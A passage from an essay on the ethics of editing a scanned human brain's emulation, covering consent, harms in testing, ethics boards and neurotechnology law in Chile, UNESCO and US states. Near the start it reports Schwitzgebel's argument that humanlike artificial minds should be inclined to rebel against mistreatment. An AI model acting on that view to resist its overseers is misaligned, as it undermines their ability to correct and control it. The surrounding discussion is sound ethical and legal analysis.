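Removing the depression falls between the two. The copy would be worse off overall if the edit also removed its ability to feel wronged. Schwitzgebel (2026) argues in the book draft *Humanlike* that artificial minds with humanlike moral standing should be both able and inclined to rebel if people mistreat them. A careful editor would therefore check that the new copy could still get angry with the company.

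Schwitzgebel and Garza might advise against making the copy at all. They also recommend not creating AI when it is unclear whether it deserves the same moral consideration as people. The translator's copy seems to be such a case, because there is disagreement over whether a copied brain would feel anything.

### Ten ways to wrong a copy

Bradley and Saad use the story of Emma, an emulation averaged from many people's scans, to identify ten wrongs that a company could easily commit while aligning an AI system (giving it goals that fit human values). They argue that a company would have to avoid or justify all ten to align a system ethically, but they don't claim that this is impossible. The table applies their list to the translator's copy.

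| Wrong | What the company does to Emma | The translator's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Makes her for its own purposes, knowing the harm she will suffer | Arises with or without an edit |
| Destruction | Deletes whole versions of her | Arises if the company runs test versions and deletes them |
| Suffering | Uses painful states to train and test her | Arises in testing, though a successful edit may reduce suffering |
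| Deception | Makes her think she has escaped or left the laboratory | Arises if tests need a false setting, or if nobody tells the copy about the edit |
| Brainwashing | Removes beliefs and goals that it dislikes | Hardly arises for the craving, but does for any added loyalty |
| Surveillance | Watches her thoughts without her knowledge | Arises if the company secretly checks whether the edit worked |
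| Exploitation | Sells her work without fair pay or free consent | An edit could make the copy less likely to object |
| Confinement | Stops her from leaving | An edit could make the copy less likely to try |
| Stunting | Limits her abilities | Arises if a useful ability goes with the depression |
| Disenfranchisement | Gives her no vote, property or contracts | Depends on the law |

An edit made before a copy first runs can wrong the copy, even though nobody is there yet, just as a company that sells a drug harmful to embryos wrongs the children born later. A company that edits a copy heavily could reply that the result is a different person, who would not otherwise have existed and so has lost nothing. This is a serious reply when the changes are drastic, but it would be hard to maintain that losing a taste for wine makes the translator's copy somebody else.

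The version that the company finally releases may be the only one whose depression was removed before it first ran. To find out whether an edit has worked, the company has to run the copy and wait. Suppose each attempt has a 5 percent chance of working, and each test takes six months of the copy's time. On average the company would run 20 versions for a total of ten years, including nine and a half years in versions where the edit failed.

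These tests could be cruel. Emma's makers expose her to exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals stay the same. A company might check that the translator's copy wouldn't relapse by telling it that its sister had died and then putting it in a virtual bar. Each failed version would go through this too.

Bradley and Saad argue that kindness to one person doesn't repair a wrong done to another, so the happiness of the released copy can't compensate the 19 that failed. The company could keep the failed versions as backups instead of deleting them, but it would then have a growing store of people and no plan for their future. It could reduce the problem by first testing its methods on models of small brain circuits, but these can't show whether a whole person will become depressed again.

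They also doubt that a company could build Emma without the ability to suffer. Disabling her pain centre from the start would probably impair her in other ways. The company would also have more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than suffering itself. It would face the same temptation with depression, where an easy edit might stop the copy from crying, complaining or missing work but leave the misery in place.

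The translator's case is easier than Emma's in one way, because the translator can agree beforehand to definite limits. Bradley and Saad object that Emma can't consent in advance to a process that produces her consent, and because she has many donors, no single person could speak for her. How good the translator's consent needs to be depends partly on who gains. Bradley and Saad point out that doctors demand stronger evidence of consent from someone giving a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having routine treatment. Removing the craving looks more like routine treatment, while an edit that mainly helps the copy work longer hours looks more like donating a kidney.

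The company might deny that the copy has any interests to protect. Bradley and Saad think that, on present evidence, it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1 percent chance that Emma has interests as important as a person's. They argue that even a 1 percent chance would require a justification, since airlines and drinks makers are not allowed to expose people to anything like that risk.

### The company

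The company is still responsible if it leaves the brain alone, because if it could remove severe depression and chooses not to, it knowingly creates someone who will suffer. Sandberg told Live Science that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of". That duty is hard to carry out without some power to repair the copy.

The case against the company is that it profits from the edits it chooses. It would start by removing depression, which almost anyone would call an illness, but it would also have a reason to stop the copy missing its sister, because the copy would then translate more pages. The company might add that less careful rivals will win the market if it holds back. Bradley and Saad reply that this argument helps create a race between companies, because every company can use it.

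Chomanski illustrates this kind of power with a story about a man called Balthasar. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, on condition that Balthasar alone controls a device in the child's body. With it he can change the child's mood, intelligence and personality, or kill the child, at any time. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone always acts justly, but wrong in a world of sadists. In the real world, Chomanski thinks the answer depends on what stops Balthasar from abusing the device.

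The company would keep this power after the copy started running, and it could harm the copy without further editing by changing the speed at which she ran. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report of a talk by Sandberg, raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to run at normal speed. At a tenth of normal speed, an hour-long call with the translator's sister would last six minutes for the copy. At a hundred times normal speed, the copy would wait more than four days for a reply that her sister sent after an hour.

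Sandberg also worries about people secretly copying or editing an emulation. In a passage that Chomanski quotes, he proposes strict privacy and legal protection or ownership of the hardware, which is "in a sense their physical bodies". The io9 article adds a list of rights, including a copy's right not to have its code changed against its will. This would help the copy once it was running. Before then the copy has no will to violate, so the right would have to protect the translator's instructions instead.

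Stopping the copy is another difficult decision. Suppose the edit fails and the copy wakes up more depressed than the translator ever was, and asks the company to switch it off. According to io9, Sandberg asked when people should shut down an emulation whose existence isn't worth experiencing, and whether they should store it indefinitely instead. Pausing seems better than deleting, because someone might find a treatment. But a paused copy costs almost nothing to keep, so the company would have little reason to restart it. A pause should therefore come with a date for review by someone outside the company.

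Chomanski would rather rely on competition than on officials. Copies that earn money could pay protection firms and switch firms if the service was bad, or choose which country to belong to. These options work only if the copy wants to protect itself, and an edit could remove that wish, so the translator would need to hire the firm before the scan. Chomanski suggests something similar for people who survive as their copies, and it seems just as useful for people who don't survive.

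### An ethics board

Independent boards have the advantage of not selling the copy's work. English law already uses a panel of this kind for surgery that destroys brain tissue to treat a mental disorder. Under section 57 of the Mental Health Act 1983, the patient must consent, and an independent doctor and two other appointed people must certify that the patient understands the operation and has agreed to it. The doctor must also certify that the treatment is appropriate.

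A similar panel could question the translator alone, on several dates, and approve each edit separately. It could forbid changes she hadn't asked for and require the company to keep the unedited scan. It would have a stronger case for approving the removal of the craving than of the depression. For the depression, it might require the company to let an unedited copy decide, with quick relief available if the copy asked.

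But a surgical patient can complain afterwards to people who recognise her as a patient. The copy could complain only if the panel's powers continued after the first run and the edit had left it able to object. According to io9, Metzinger has pointed out that the first conscious machines would have no representatives on any ethics committee. Bradley and Saad think a welfare officer inside the company would help but would give Emma much less than a proper say.

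Governments could also license the companies. Chomanski fears that the industry would gain control of the licences, and he cites studies in which child protection investigations had no effect on children's well-being. These are reasons to check whether a panel works, but they don't show that the translator would be safer without one.

### The legislature and the law in late 2026

Only a legislature can settle whether the copy is a person or the company's property, and what the scanned person, the copy and the owner may each decide depends on the answer. Sandberg's warning about central power is a reason not to leave every decision to the legislature. A bad law affects everyone, while a person who makes a mistake about her own body mostly harms herself. Copying weakens this argument for individual choice, because the company could sell 10,000 copies with the same bad edit.

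Legislators also answer to voters, and the copy may not have a vote. Bradley and Saad count this as a wrong, but Sandberg told Live Science that if copies could vote, people could gain extra votes by making cheap copies of themselves. A company that could both copy voters and edit their opinions would be an even greater threat to elections.

Chile has gone furthest in protecting the brain by law. A clause in its constitution requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity (Diario Oficial, 2021). Ordinary legislation sets the conditions for using technology on people, and must give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. The senators who proposed the clause wanted to protect the mind as neurotechnology advanced (Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383*, 2024).

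One of those senators, Guido Girardi, later brought the case that tested it. He had bought Insight, a headset that records the brain's electrical activity, and complained that its maker, Emotiv, did not adequately protect his brain data. The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected his claim, but in August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. The judges also held that accepting a product's terms doesn't count as consent to research.

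By the same reasoning, the translator's agreement to a scan would not extend to an edit. However, the clause protects information that comes from brain activity, and a preserved brain has no activity. A scan of its structure might fall outside the literal wording, although a court could decide that the senators' purpose covers it. The clause also leaves open whether the copy would be one of the people it protects.

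In November 2025 UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, the first global standard on the subject. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* explains that it covers neurotechnology from design to disposal and addresses companies and research organisations as well as governments, but is not legally binding. The translator therefore could not sue the company for ignoring it, though a government could use it in writing a law about brain scans.

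Some definitions of neurotechnology mention emulation. In an editorial on the Chilean clause, Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák quote one that includes devices and procedures used to "emulate" the neural systems of natural persons, which matches the OECD's 2019 definition. That describes what the company would do to the translator. But in law a natural person is a living human being, so the definition does not make the copy a natural person.

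Several US states have passed laws that bear more directly on the copy. Under Idaho's 2022 statute, artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. These laws also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment, so legislators were probably not thinking of copied people.

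If a court decided that an emulation was a form of AI, the translator's copy could not be a legal person in those states. It could not own its hardware, hire a protection firm or sue the company. In *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*, Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman (2026) calls for further laws that would stop people from mistaking AI agents for sentient beings. He is concerned about software that imitates consciousness, but a broadly written rule might also require the company to remove the copy's complaints.

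None of these laws settles whether the translator may authorise an edit on her copy's behalf, whether the copy may later have it reversed, who owns the unedited scan, or whether deleting a failed version is more serious than deleting a file. Sandberg raised related questions with Live Science, such as whether a copy takes over the original's contracts, marriage and property. For now, the translator's best protection is probably a detailed contract with the company. Once the scan had killed her, her executor might be able to enforce the contract, but would have to act for her estate and heirs, who might own shares in the company.
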